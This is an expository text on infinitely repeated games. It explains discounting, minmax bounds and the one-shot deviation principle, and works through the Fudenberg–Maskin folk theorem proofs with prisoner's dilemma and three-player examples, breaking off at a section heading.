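# Folk theorems for patient players, and the Bellman equation for equilibrium payoffs at a given discount factor

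## Repeated games, discounting and equilibrium payoffs

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision again and again, each time with some record of what happened before. Economists use these games to study collusion among firms, informal insurance, and agreements inside organizations that hold because the parties want to keep their relationship going. Repetition matters because players can make their later behaviour depend on earlier behaviour. Behaviour that would be foolish in a single encounter can then be part of an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which no player gains by deviating alone.

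Usually many such patterns exist. The folk theorem describes which payoffs they can yield when the players are very patient. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved its best-known version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. The answer is seldom as simple for players with a given degree of impatience. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published the main general tool for that case in 1990, an equation whose unknown is a set of payoffs. Both results use the same few definitions.

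### The stage game and its repetition

The n players repeat a one-shot game called the stage game. Each player i has a finite set of actions and a payoff function uᵢ, where uᵢ(a) is player i's payoff from the action profile a, the list of all players' actions. A player may also choose a mixed action, which randomizes over these pure actions, and uᵢ then denotes the expected payoff.

The game has infinitely many periods, numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each period the players choose actions simultaneously and then see exactly what everyone did, an assumption called perfect monitoring. The history at period t is the list of all past action profiles, hᵗ = (a⁰, a¹, …, aᵗ⁻¹). A strategy specifies a player's action, possibly random, after every history, including histories that could never occur if the player followed it. Strategies are therefore very large objects, since even two players with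 two actions each can generate more than a million different histories in ten periods.

Repeated games are tractable because the game after any history is the same as the original game, an infinite repetition of the same stage game. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, calls this a "straightforward recursive structure", and nearly every result for a fixed discount factor depends on it.

To compare streams of payoffs, players discount. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, player i's average payoff from the path a⁰, a¹, a², … is

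Uᵢ = (1 − δ) [ uᵢ(a⁰) + δuᵢ(a¹) + δ²uᵢ(a²) + … ].

The factor 1 − δ puts the result on the scale of the stage game: a player who gets 5 in every period has an average payoff of 5. Write wᵢ for the continuation payoff, the average payoff that player i expects from the next period on. The formula then splits into today and everything later:

Uᵢ = (1 − δ) uᵢ(a⁰) + δwᵢ.

At δ = 0.9, today's payoff has a weight of one tenth and future payoffs together have a weight of nine tenths, so patient players can lose a lot if a threat of future punishment is carried out.

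The discount factor δ can reflect impatience, uncertainty about whether there will be a next period, or both. With a rate of time preference ρ, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 1/(1 + ρ) now. If the game ends after each period with probability ω, next period's payoff is worth less now even to a player with no impatience. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, combines both effects as δ = (1 − ω)/(1 + ρ).

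On the second reading, the game almost surely ends, but it behaves like an infinite one because no period is ever known to be the last. Rasmusen contrasts a game of exactly eight periods with one that has an expected length of eight. After seven periods, the first has one period left, while the second, if it is still running, has an expected eight to go. This difference matters a great deal because when the stage game has only one equilibrium and everybody knows the final period, the players must play that equilibrium in the final period. Nothing they do in the period before can change that, so they must play the equilibrium then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

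The theory treats the two readings of the discount factor as interchangeable, but people may not. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*, compared four ways of inducing a discount factor in experiments and found that subjects defected more when they expected longer interactions, even at the same discount rate.

### What an equilibrium can and cannot pay

A strategy profile assigns one strategy to each player. It is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if no player can get a higher average payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Two limits on equilibrium payoffs follow almost immediately from this definition.

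The first is feasibility. An average payoff vector (one number per player) is a weighted average of stage-game payoff vectors, with weights 1 − δ, (1 − δ)δ, (1 − δ)δ² and so on. It therefore lies in the convex hull of the stage-game payoffs, the smallest convex set that contains u(a) for every pure action profile a, and the points of this hull are called feasible payoffs. Players can reach any of them with public randomization, a random signal that they all see before each period and can use to coordinate. If they are patient enough, they can instead alternate between action profiles. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, reports that if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, strategies in the discounted game can reach every feasible payoff exactly.

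All of this assumes that the players share one discount factor δ. Players with different discount factors can trade payoffs across time. For example, consider a game whose two best outcomes give payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3), where player 2 is less patient. If they play player 2's preferred outcome in period 0 and player 1's in every later period, their average payoffs add up to 4 + 2(δ₁ − δ₂), which exceeds 4, the largest total for any feasible payoff vector. The report assumes a common discount factor from here on.

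The second limit comes from what a player can secure alone. Suppose the others want to hurt player i as much as possible, and player i replies as well as possible to whatever they do. The lowest payoff to which they can hold player i is the minmax payoff,

mᵢ = min over α₋ᵢ of max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ),

where α₋ᵢ lists the mixed actions of the other players, who randomize independently of one another.

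No Nash equilibrium can give player i less than mᵢ. After any history, player i knows the others' strategies and has seen the same past as they have, so player i knows the probabilities of their next actions. A best reply to those probabilities earns at least mᵢ in that period, by the definition of mᵢ. Playing such a best reply in every period therefore gives an average payoff of at least mᵢ, and an equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. The argument relies on the shared past, and Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games* that it fails if the others can condition their actions on correlated private information.

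The bound applies to a player's average payoff, so a player may receive much less than the minmax payoff in a single period of an equilibrium, provided higher payoffs in later periods make up for it.

Randomizing can make a punishment harsher, as in the standard example of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 2 has to punish with a pure action, player 1 can match it and get 1, the highest payoff in the game, so the minmax payoff with pure punishments is 1. Now suppose player 2 shows heads with probability q. Player 1 can respond to q but not to the side player 2 is about to show, so player 1's best reply earns the larger of 2q − 1 and 1 − 2q. This is smallest at q = 1/2, where it equals 0, so the true minmax payoff is 0.

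With three or more players, the punishers could sometimes push a player's payoff lower still by coordinating on a signal that the player cannot see. Fudenberg and Maskin set this possibility aside, as most of the literature does. A harder problem with mixed punishments is that the other players see only the action played and cannot tell whether the punisher really randomized, so the proofs have to deal with this separately.

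Let F* be the set of feasible payoff vectors that give every player i at least mᵢ. Every equilibrium payoff vector lies in F*, whatever the discount factor.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The running example is a stage game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Player 1 chooses the row, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −3, 2 |
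| **Defect** | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns 2 rather than 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 rather than −3 if the other defects, so the only equilibrium of the one-shot game is for both to defect. Defecting is also the worst that one player can do to the other, and the best reply to it earns 0, so both minmax payoffs are 0.

With player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical, the feasible set is a triangle with corners (−3, 2), (1, 1) and (2, −3). The point (0, 0) lies inside it. Removing the points where either player's payoff is negative leaves F*, a kite with corners (0, 0), (5/4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5/4). The corner (5/4, 0) comes from putting weight 3/4 on mutual cooperation and 1/4 on the outcome in which player 1 alone defects. Player 1 then gets 3/4 + 2/4 and player 2 gets 3/4 − 3/4. Along the edge from (1, 1) to (5/4, 0), each unit that player 1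 gains lowers player 2's payoff by four units.

### Credible threats and the one-shot deviation principle

Nash equilibrium allows players to make threats they would not want to carry out, because it only requires each player's strategy to be a best response to the others' at the start of the game. Subgame perfection, the usual remedy, requires the continuation strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history. A subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists, because the players can repeat an equilibrium of the stage game regardless of the past. V(δ) denotes the set of average payoff vectors of all subgame-perfect equilibria at discount factor δ. It is a subset of F*, and since the minmax argument applies after every history, continuation payoffs also lie in F*, so no credible threat can give a player less than the minmax payoff from the next period on.

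By the one-shot deviation principle, a strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player, after any history, can gain by changing his or her action in that one period and then returning to the original strategy. Checking subgame perfection directly would mean considering infinitely many histories and, after each, infinitely many ways to deviate. With the principle, we need to check only one-period deviations after each history.

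One direction is immediate, since a profitable single change is a profitable deviation. For the other, suppose that after some history a player can raise their average payoff by ε with a complicated deviation, perhaps one that never ends. Let M be the largest difference between any two of that player's stage-game payoffs. Changes made T or more periods later can affect the average payoff by at most δᵀM. If T is large enough that this is less than ε, the player can drop those later changes and still gain. In the prisoner's dilemma M is 5, so with δ = 0.9 and a gain of 0.1, changes in the first 38 periods are enough.

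The remaining plan is finite, so we can work backward from the last period in which it departs from the original strategy. Each departure in that period is a single change followed by a return to the original strategy. If one of these changes is profitable where it occurs, we have found a profitable single change. If none is, we can restore the original actions in that period without lowering the player's payoff, then repeat the argument for the period before. Because the plan as a whole is profitable, we must find a profitable single change before we have restored the entire original strategy.

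The first step used discounting, which makes the distant future too light to account for the whole gain. Without discounting or a similar condition, the one-shot deviation principle can fail. LSE's lecture notes *Repeated Games* give a one-person counterexample. Someone chooses a or b in every period forever and receives 1 for choosing a infinitely often, otherwise 0. Always choosing b is a mistake, yet no single change improves on it. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. It proves the principle for any decision problem that meets a mild consistency condition and in which the payoffs of two paths grow close when the paths agree for long enough.

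The words "after any history" are necessary, as tit-for-tat shows. This is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last action. If both players use it in the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat gets 2, −3, 2, −3 and so on, an average of (2 − 3δ)/(1 + δ). This is no better than the 1 from continued cooperation when δ ≥ 1/4. But a player who defects for ever gets 2 in the first period and 0 afterwards, an average of 2(1 − δ), which exceeds 1 when δ < 1/2. So when 1/4 ≤ δ < 1/2, no single deviation on the path of play is profitable, yet tit-for-tat is not even a Nash equilibrium.

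Tit-for-tat is never subgame-perfect in this game, however patient the players are. After player 1 alone defects, it requires player 1 to cooperate while player 2 defects. Player 1's payoffs then alternate −3, 2, −3, 2, and their discounted average is negative for every δ below 1. If player 1 defected again instead, both players would defect from then on, and player 1 would get 0 in every period.

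### When permanent defection supports cooperation

A blunter threat works. Let both players cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and defect for ever once anybody has, a strategy known as grim trigger. By the one-shot deviation principle there are only two kinds of history to check. After a defection, the players repeat the stage-game equilibrium. A player who cooperates for one period gets −3 instead of 0 and changes nothing later, so nobody deviates. Before any defection, cooperating yields an average of 1, and defecting yields 2 today and a continuation payoff of 0. Nobody deviates if

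1 ≥ (1 − δ) · 2 + δ · 0,

that is, if δ ≥ 1/2. Below 1/2 the deviation pays and the equilibrium breaks down.

No strategy profile sustains (1, 1) at a lower discount factor than grim trigger does. The point (1, 1) is a corner of the feasible set, so an average payoff of (1, 1) requires mutual cooperation in every period. A player who defects gets 2 today and, by the minmax bound, at least 0 from tomorrow on. Grim trigger holds the defector to exactly 0. Hence (1, 1) belongs to V(δ) exactly when δ ≥ 1/2.

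This condition does not depend on the loss of 3 to a lone cooperator. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives a general version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives 0 and a lone defector gets 1 + g. The threshold is then g/(1 + g), whatever the lone cooperator loses. Real players do seem to care about that loss. Pooling experiments with 2,415 subjects, Dal Bó and Fréchette found less cooperation where the loss was larger. The threshold still partly predicts behaviour. By the seventh repeated game, 49 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round where an equilibrium could support cooperation, against 14 per cent where none could. Just over half therefore defected even where cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and V(δ) does not tell us which of the possible equilibrium payoffs people will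 reach.

The calculation above dealt with one payoff vector, and it was easy because the harshest possible punishment was an equilibrium of the stage game. In many games it is not, and punishing lowers the punishers' own payoffs. The first question, which Fudenberg and Maskin asked, is what happens to the whole set V(δ) as δ approaches 1, and in particular whether it fills out F*. The second is which payoffs belong to V(δ) at a given δ, such as 0.6 or 0.9. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, says this is usually hard to answer, and that researchers who succeed do so more often numerically than analytically.

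## The Fudenberg–Maskin theorem for two players

Fudenberg and Maskin took up the old question of whether V(δ) fills F* as δ approaches 1. Earlier theorems had answered it for Nash equilibrium, for part of F*, and for players who do not discount. The hard part was combining credible punishments with discounting. A punishment must deter deviations without hurting the punishers so much that they refuse to carry it out.

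### The Nash version

In the 1950s, several game theorists conjectured that rational players could cooperate if their game went on long enough. The idea circulated as folklore, hence the name "folk theorem". Robert Aumann stated and proved a precise general version in 1959, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). In Aumann's version, players care only about their long-run average payoff.

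If a feasible payoff vector v gives each player i strictly more than the minmax payoff mᵢ, then for δ close enough to 1 the discounted repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with average payoffs v. The players play actions that yield v, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. If bᵢ is player i's highest payoff in the stage game, a deviation yields at most (1 − δ)bᵢ + δmᵢ, which is less than vᵢ when δ is close to 1. If the players need a public signal to reach v, an unlucky draw may give player i less than vᵢ today, but today's payoff has a weight of only 1 − δ, so the argument still holds.

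The theorem's requirement that each player get strictly more than the minmax payoff is necessary. Sorin describes a three-player game in which players 1 and 2 in effect play matching pennies for a prize of 1, and player 3 has no decision to make. Player 3 gets 1 in one of the four outcomes and 0 in the others. The minmax payoffs of players 1 and 2 are 1/2 each, and their payoffs always add up to 1, so in equilibrium both must randomize evenly in every period. Player 3 then gets 1/4. The vector (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) belongs to F*, but no equilibrium yields it, however patient the players are.

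A more serious weakness is that the punishers may not want to punish. Ali's UC San Diego notes illustrate this with a game in which Ann chooses the row and Bob the column.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 5, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **D** | 6, 2 | 0, −10 |

Bob can hold Ann to 0 by playing R, and Ann can hold Bob to 2 by playing D, so the minmax payoffs are 0 and 2. Suppose the players aim for (5, 5). Ann can gain 1 today by switching to D. If Bob then plays R forever, her average payoff from deviating is 6(1 − δ), which is at most 5 when δ ≥ 1/6. So (5, 5) is a Nash equilibrium payoff vector even for rather impatient players. But punishing Ann gives Bob −10 in every period, while L would give him at least 2, so she has no reason to believe that he would carry out the punishment.

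### Friedman's theorem

One way to make a punishment credible is to use an equilibrium of the stage game, which the players are willing to repeat for ever. Friedman (1971) used this method in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Suppose a stage-game equilibrium gives each player i the payoff eᵢ, and take any feasible v with vᵢ > eᵢ for every player. If δ is close enough to 1, the players can support v by switching to the stage-game equilibrium for ever after a deviation. The condition is the same as before, with eᵢ in place of mᵢ, and grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is a special case. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibrium, but his strategies are also subgame-perfect.

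Economists use this version most often because its strategies are so simple. Suppose n identical firms set prices and share the market equally if they all charge the monopoly price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole monopoly profit for one period, after which every firm prices at cost and earns nothing. Staying in the cartel gives each firm 1/n of the monopoly profit in every period, so the cartel holds if 1/n ≥ 1 − δ. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and ten firms need at least 0.9.

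In the prisoner's dilemma, the stage-game equilibrium gives both players exactly their minmax payoffs, so Friedman's theorem covers every payoff vector that the Nash version covers. In other games it can leave out many of them. In the game between Ann and Bob, the only stage-game equilibrium is (D, L), which gives Ann 6. No feasible payoff vector gives her more, so the theorem covers none of them.

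Fudenberg and Maskin mention a less contrived gap, the Stackelberg outcome of a duopoly, in which one firm leads and the other adapts to it. Suppose two firms choose quantities, with a unit cost of 1 and a price of 13 minus total output. In the stage-game equilibrium, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. In the Stackelberg outcome, the leader produces 6 units and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9. The follower's minmax payoff is 0, because the leader could produce enough to leave it no profitable output. The follower's payoff of 9 is above this minmax but below its equilibrium payoff of 16, so Friedman's theorem does not establish whether patient firms could sustain the Stackelberg outcome.

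### Players who do not discount

The other early approach kept the full range of payoffs and dropped discounting. If players care only about their long-run average payoff, every vector in F* is the payoff vector of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. This result appears in *Long-Term Competition* (Aumann and Shapley, 1994), which had circulated since 1976, and in *Equilibrium in Supergames* (Rubinstein, 1994), which also printed work from the 1970s. Rubinstein notes that Aumann and Shapley discovered the theorem at the same time as he did.

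Punishing is easy under this criterion because no finite number of periods affects a long-run average. In Sorin's version of the proof, the players respond to a deviation in period n by minmaxing the deviator until his or her average payoff so far is within 1/n of the target, and then return to the target. The punishers lose nothing in the long run, so they have no reason to refuse. The tolerance has to shrink with n because otherwise a player could make a small permanent gain by deviating repeatedly.

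This makes punishments credible almost automatically, which is a doubtful way to model players who dislike punishing others. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion*, used a stricter standard. A player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if its running total is eventually ahead by some fixed amount and stays ahead. A single period's payoff can now matter, so punishers need a reason to punish, and the strategies give them one through a hierarchy of threats. If Bob fails to minmax Ann when he is supposed to, Ann minmaxes him for long enough to make his refusal unprofitable. If Ann fails to minmax him, Bob minmaxes her for even longer, and so on.

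Under the overtaking criterion, the punishments can grow without limit because a loss in the distant future counts as much as a loss today. Discounting rules this out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Aumann and Shapley with showing that discounting can make the set of subgame-perfect outcomes significantly smaller than the set of Nash outcomes.

### Why ever-longer punishments fail

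Fudenberg and Maskin show the problem with this game.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

C is better than D whatever the other player does, so the only stage-game equilibrium is (C, C), which gives both players their highest payoff. To minmax an opponent, a player chooses D. The opponent's best reply is C, which gives the opponent 0 and the punisher −2. Both players' minmax payoffs are therefore 0.

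Suppose the players aim for (ε, ε), with ε between 0 and 1. Before each period, a public signal tells them to play (C, C) with probability (1 + ε)/2 and (D, D) otherwise, which gives each an expected payoff of (1 + ε)/2 − (1 − ε)/2 = ε. Both would do better at (1, 1), which is also available, but a folk theorem has to cover every payoff vector above the minmax point, including inefficient ones.

When the signal picks (D, D), a player who switches to C gets 0 instead of −1. Suppose that the other player responds by minmaxing the deviator for t₁ periods, after which both return to the target. Write x₁ for δ raised to the power t₁. Following the signal yields −(1 − δ) + δε, and deviating yields δεx₁, because the deviator gets 0 until the punishment ends. So the punishment deters the deviation if

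−(1 − δ) + δε ≥ δεx₁.

A long enough punishment satisfies this whenever δ > 1/(1 + ε).

The punisher, however, has to accept −2 in each of those t₁ periods. By playing C in the first of them instead, the punisher gets 1 today and then suffers a punishment of t₂ periods. With x₂ for δ raised to the power t₂, the punisher goes along with the plan only if

−2(1 − x₁) + εx₁ ≥ (1 − δ) + δεx₂.

The same condition links the second punishment to the third, and in general the k-th to the next. Rearranged, it is

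δεxₖ₊₁ ≤ (2 + ε)xₖ − (3 − δ).

No sequence of punishment lengths satisfies this at every step. To see why, let x* = (3 − δ)/(2 + ε(1 − δ)), the value at which the condition would hold with equality for xₖ = xₖ₊₁ = x*. Since ε < 1, x* is greater than 1. Every xₖ is less than 1, being a power of δ, so it lies below x*. Subtracting the condition from the equality at x* gives

x* − xₖ₊₁ ≥ [(2 + ε)/(δε)] (x* − xₖ).

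The factor in square brackets is greater than 3, so the gap below x* more than triples with every further punishment. After finitely many steps, xₖ₊₁ would have to be negative, which is impossible for a power of δ. The argument works for every δ below 1.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, for example, the first punishment has to last at least 3 periods, the second 18 and the third 187. No fourth punishment can enforce the third, because a player who has to punish for 187 periods expects an average payoff of about −1.6, while refusing yields at least 0 even if the other player then plays D forever. Raising δ to 0.999 allows only one more level. Without discounting, each punishment would need to be about five times as long as the one before, and the sequence could continue indefinitely.

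Punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim, so each refusal to punish calls for a harsher threat than the last. But with discounting, there is a limit to how harsh a threat can be.

### The theorem

Fudenberg and Maskin proved that two players do not need such a hierarchy. Their Theorem 1 covers any two-player stage game and any feasible payoff vector v = (v₁, v₂) with v₁ > m₁ and v₂ > m₂. For each such v there is a δ̲ < 1 such that, for every δ in (δ̲, 1), the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with average payoffs exactly v.

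The threshold δ̲ may depend on the target v, so the theorem does not provide one threshold that works for all targets. The theorem also assumes public randomization, without which the players might only get close to v.

The proof below treats randomized punishments as observable, an assumption that Fudenberg and Maskin remove later in their paper.

### The proof

Subtracting a constant from each player's payoffs changes no incentives, so we can assume that both minmax payoffs are 0. Let M₁ and M₂ be actions, possibly mixed, with which players 1 and 2 minmax each other. If they play these actions at the same time, player i gets gᵢ = uᵢ(M₁, M₂). This is at most 0, because a best reply to the opponent's action earns 0.

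The equilibrium strategies are short enough to state in full:

- Play the target, using the public signal if v requires it.
- After any deviation, by either player, play (M₁, M₂) for T periods and then return to the target.
- If anyone deviates during those T periods, start them again from the beginning.

At the start of a punishment, player i's average payoff is

pᵢ = (1 − δᵀ)gᵢ + δᵀvᵢ.

By the one-shot deviation principle, it is enough to check single deviations from the target and single deviations during a punishment.

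Take the target first. Let dᵢ be the difference between player i's highest and lowest payoffs in the stage game. A deviation cannot gain more than dᵢ today, even if the signal has just picked the worst outcome for player i. It lowers the continuation payoff from vᵢ to pᵢ. So player i follows the target if

(1 − δ)dᵢ ≤ δ(vᵢ − pᵢ).

From the formula for pᵢ, the loss vᵢ − pᵢ equals (1 − δᵀ)(vᵢ − gᵢ), which is at least (1 − δᵀ)vᵢ because gᵢ ≤ 0. Substituting this and dividing by 1 − δ, we find that the condition holds whenever

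(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)vᵢ ≥ dᵢ.

As δ approaches 1, the left side approaches Tvᵢ, so if we choose T greater than dᵢ/vᵢ for both players, the inequality holds for all δ close enough to 1. This step requires vᵢ to be strictly above the minmax payoff, since no T would be long enough if vᵢ were 0.

If a punishment has k periods left, including the current one, going along with it gives player i an average payoff of (1 − δᵏ)gᵢ + δᵏvᵢ. This is at least pᵢ, because the remaining punishment is no longer than a full one. Deviating yields at most 0 today, since the opponent is playing a minmax action, and restarts the punishment tomorrow, so the average payoff from deviating is at most δpᵢ. Player i therefore has no reason to deviate as long as pᵢ ≥ 0. For a fixed T, pᵢ approaches vᵢ > 0 as δ approaches 1, so this condition also holds once δ is high enough.

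Both conditions become easier to satisfy as δ rises, so they hold for both players once δ is above some threshold, which completes the proof. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version, the length of the punishment can vary with δ, but a fixed length is enough.

A longer punishment deters deviations from the target more strongly, but it also lowers pᵢ, and if pᵢ falls below 0, player i would rather take 0 today and restart the punishment tomorrow. Both conditions can be met when δ is near 1, because T periods of punishment then lower the average payoff only slightly, and a single deviation raises it by even less.

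The strategies need no hierarchy of threats because the punisher and the victim go through the same punishment. Each minmaxes the other, so neither can earn more than 0 by refusing, and refusing only delays the return to the target. The proof requires actions that minmax every player at once, which always exist with two players but may not with three or more.

The strategies also ignore most of the history, since the same T periods follow every deviation, no matter who deviated or how often. Fudenberg and Maskin took the idea of history-free punishments from Dilip Abreu's work. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu 1988), a strategy profile consists of an initial path of play and a punishment path for any deviation. With pure strategies, as Sorin explains, one punishment path for each player is enough to support every equilibrium path, and the punishment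 need not depend on what the deviator did or when.

In the game between Ann and Bob, a single period of punishment is enough to make (5, 5) credible. After a deviation, Bob plays R and Ann plays D for one period, and they then return to (U, L). The punishment outweighs Ann's gain of 1 from deviating if δ ≥ 1/5. Bob's average payoff at the start of a punishment is −10(1 − δ) + 5δ. He could get 2 today by playing L instead, so he carries out the punishment only if this average is at least 2, his minmax payoff, which requires δ ≥ 0.8. The Nash equilibrium required only δ ≥ 1/6; δ must be higher here because Bob needs a reason to carry out his threat.

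### One period of mutual punishment

The same approach supports (ε, ε) in the game where the longer and longer punishments failed. The players follow the public signal as before. After any deviation they both play D for one period and then return to the signal, and if anyone deviates from the punishment they repeat it. The average payoff at the start of a punishment is

p = −(1 − δ) + δε.

When the signal picks (C, C), a deviation lowers today's payoff from 1 to −2 and brings on a punishment, so nobody deviates. When it picks (D, D), following it yields −1 today and ε from tomorrow on, which is also an average of p. Switching to C yields 0 today and p from tomorrow on, an average of δp. The players obey if p ≥ δp, which means p ≥ 0. A player who is in the middle of a punishment faces exactly the same choice, so one condition covers everything:

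−(1 − δ) + δε ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + ε).

The players therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.67 for ε = 0.5, 0.91 for ε = 0.1 and 0.99 for ε = 0.01. As the target gets closer to the minmax point, the players receive a smaller reward after a period at −1, so they must be more patient to accept that period.

A calculation for this particular game gives a much better result than the general proof. For ε = 0.1, the proof requires T to exceed 3/0.1, or at least 31 periods, and its conditions then hold only when δ is at least about 0.998. These requirements are stricter than necessary because the proof allows for the largest conceivable gain from a deviation and leaves out the −1 that a deviator receives in each period of the punishment. Longer punishments are harmful in this game because the players accept T periods of (D, D) only if δᵀ ≥ 1/(1 + ε), which becomes harder to satisfy as T grows.

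The bound 1/(1 + ε) applies to this one-period strategy, but other strategies can support (ε, ε) at lower discount factors. In *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) use a punishment of random length for a different class of two-player games, and it also works here. After each period of (D, D), a public signal either ends the punishment, with probability (1 − δ)/δ, or restarts it. Once it ends, the players play (C, C) for ever. The punishment has an average payoff of 0, because the loss of 1 − δ today equals the expected gain of δ · (1 − δ)/δ later. A player who deviates gets 0 today and faces the same punishment tomorrow, so deviating gains nothing. The punishment is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever the probability is at most 1, which requires δ ≥ 1/2. To reach (ε, ε), the players use an initial signal to select (C, C) for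 ever with probability ε and this zero-payoff equilibrium otherwise.

If δ < 1/2, no equilibrium gives payoffs (ε, ε). Playing D instead of C lowers a player's payoff today by at least 1 and can raise the continuation payoff by at most 1, from 0 to 1. At these discount factors the future gain is too small to offset the loss today, so both players choose C in every period and V(δ) contains only (1, 1).

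## Three or more players: rewarding those who punish

In the two-player proof, both players minmax each other at the same time. With three players this may be impossible, because player 1 may have no single action that helps player 2 minmax player 3 and also helps player 3 minmax player 2. Fudenberg and Maskin found that the folk theorem itself can be false with three players.

### A three-player counterexample

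Three players each choose A or B. Each player gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If player 2 chooses A and player 3 chooses B, player 1 gets 0 from either action, so player 1's minmax payoff is 0. By symmetry, the other players' minmax payoffs are also 0. Since the players always receive the same payoff, the feasible set is the line segment from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and F* is the whole segment.

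The three players cannot all minmax one another at once. Every pair would have to choose different actions, and with only two actions some pair must choose the same one. Randomizing does not help. Let αᵢ be the probability that player i chooses A. At least two of the three probabilities, say α₂ and α₃, lie on the same side of 1/2. If both are at least 1/2, player 1 can choose A and get α₂α₃, which is at least 1/4. If both are at most 1/2, player 1 can choose B and get (1 − α₂)(1 − α₃), which is also at least 1/4. So whatever the three probabilities are, at least one player has an action that yields 1/4 or more.

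It follows that no subgame-perfect equilibrium pays less than 1/4. Fix any δ below 1, and let v̲ be the greatest lower bound on the players' common payoff in such equilibria. Take an equilibrium with payoff v. In the first period, whatever the public signal, some player can get at least 1/4 today. The continuation payoff is then at least v̲, because the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium after every history. This player must not gain by deviating, and all three players have the same payoff, so

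v ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δv̲.

We can choose equilibria with v as close to v̲ as we like, so v̲ ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δv̲, which means v̲ ≥ 1/4.

The stage game has an equilibrium that reaches this bound. If all three players toss fair coins, each gets 1/4 and cannot gain by deviating. Another equilibrium, in which everyone chooses A, gives each player 1. An initial public signal can select which of the two is played forever, so any expected payoff in between is also possible. V(δ) therefore consists of the vectors (v, v, v) with 1/4 ≤ v ≤ 1, at every discount factor below 1. Without discounting, however, the theorem of Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein also covers the vectors with v below 1/4, so the set of equilibrium payoffs jumps at δ = 1.

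Low payoffs are still possible in Nash equilibrium, because players 2 and 3 can threaten to mismatch forever if player 1 deviates. But carrying out this threat hurts them as much as it hurts player 1. If one of them stops punishing, the others can penalize that player only by lowering everyone's payoff further.

### A reward after each punishment

Fudenberg and Maskin's Theorem 2 rules out such games with a condition called full dimensionality, which requires F* to have as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, F* must be a solid, not a flat figure or a line. Under this condition, as with two players, every feasible v that gives each player i more than mᵢ belongs to V(δ) once δ is above some threshold δ̲ < 1.

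As in the two-player proof, we set every minmax payoff to 0, assume for now that players can see one another's mixed actions, and write dᵢ for the difference between player i's highest and lowest stage-game payoffs.

For each player i, we need a payoff vector x(i) for the players to move to after they have punished player i. Write xⱼ(i) for player j's payoff in this vector. The vectors must lie in F* and satisfy, for every player i and every other player j,

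0 < xᵢ(i) < vᵢ and xᵢ(i) < xᵢ(j).

Player i is then worse off after being punished than at the target or after anyone else is punished. The difference xᵢ(j) − xᵢ(i) acts as player i's reward for helping to punish player j.

The strategies have a phase for the target, a phase for punishment and a phase for rewards:

- Play the target v, using the public signal if v requires it.
- If player i alone deviates, the others minmax player i for T periods, while player i plays a best reply.
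- After those T periods, play x(i) for ever.
- If any player j alone deviates from a punishment or from the play that follows it, start punishing player j. Ignore deviations by two or more players at once.

The last rule costs nothing, because equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone.

Player i's average payoff at the start of his or her own punishment is pᵢ = δᵀxᵢ(i). The one-shot deviation principle lets us check the phases one at a time.

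*Rewards after player i's punishment.* The two-player check for the target applies here, with xᵢ(i) in place of vᵢ. Player i does not deviate if

(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)xᵢ(i) ≥ dᵢ.

If we choose T greater than dᵢ/xᵢ(i) for every player, this holds once δ is close enough to 1.

In the reward phase after another player j's punishment, player i gets xᵢ(j), which exceeds xᵢ(i). Deviating leads to the same punishment as before, so player i loses more by deviating, while the possible gain today is still at most dᵢ.

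*The target.* The same argument applies, since vᵢ also exceeds xᵢ(i).

During player i's own punishment, the other players minmax i, so a deviation by i yields at most 0 today. It also restarts the punishment, which delays the positive payoff xᵢ(i).

Suppose player i has to punish player j by minmaxing j for k more periods. With T fixed, player i's average payoff from doing so approaches xᵢ(j) as δ approaches 1, however low its payoffs are in those k periods. The average payoff from refusing approaches xᵢ(i), which is lower. So player i carries out the punishment if δ is high enough.

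There are finitely many conditions, so a single threshold δ̲ works for all of them, and the proof is complete once we have the vectors x(i). The matching game has no such vectors. Its players always get the same payoff, so the conditions would require x₁(1) < x₁(2) = x₂(2) < x₂(1) = x₁(1), a contradiction.

### An example with costly punishments

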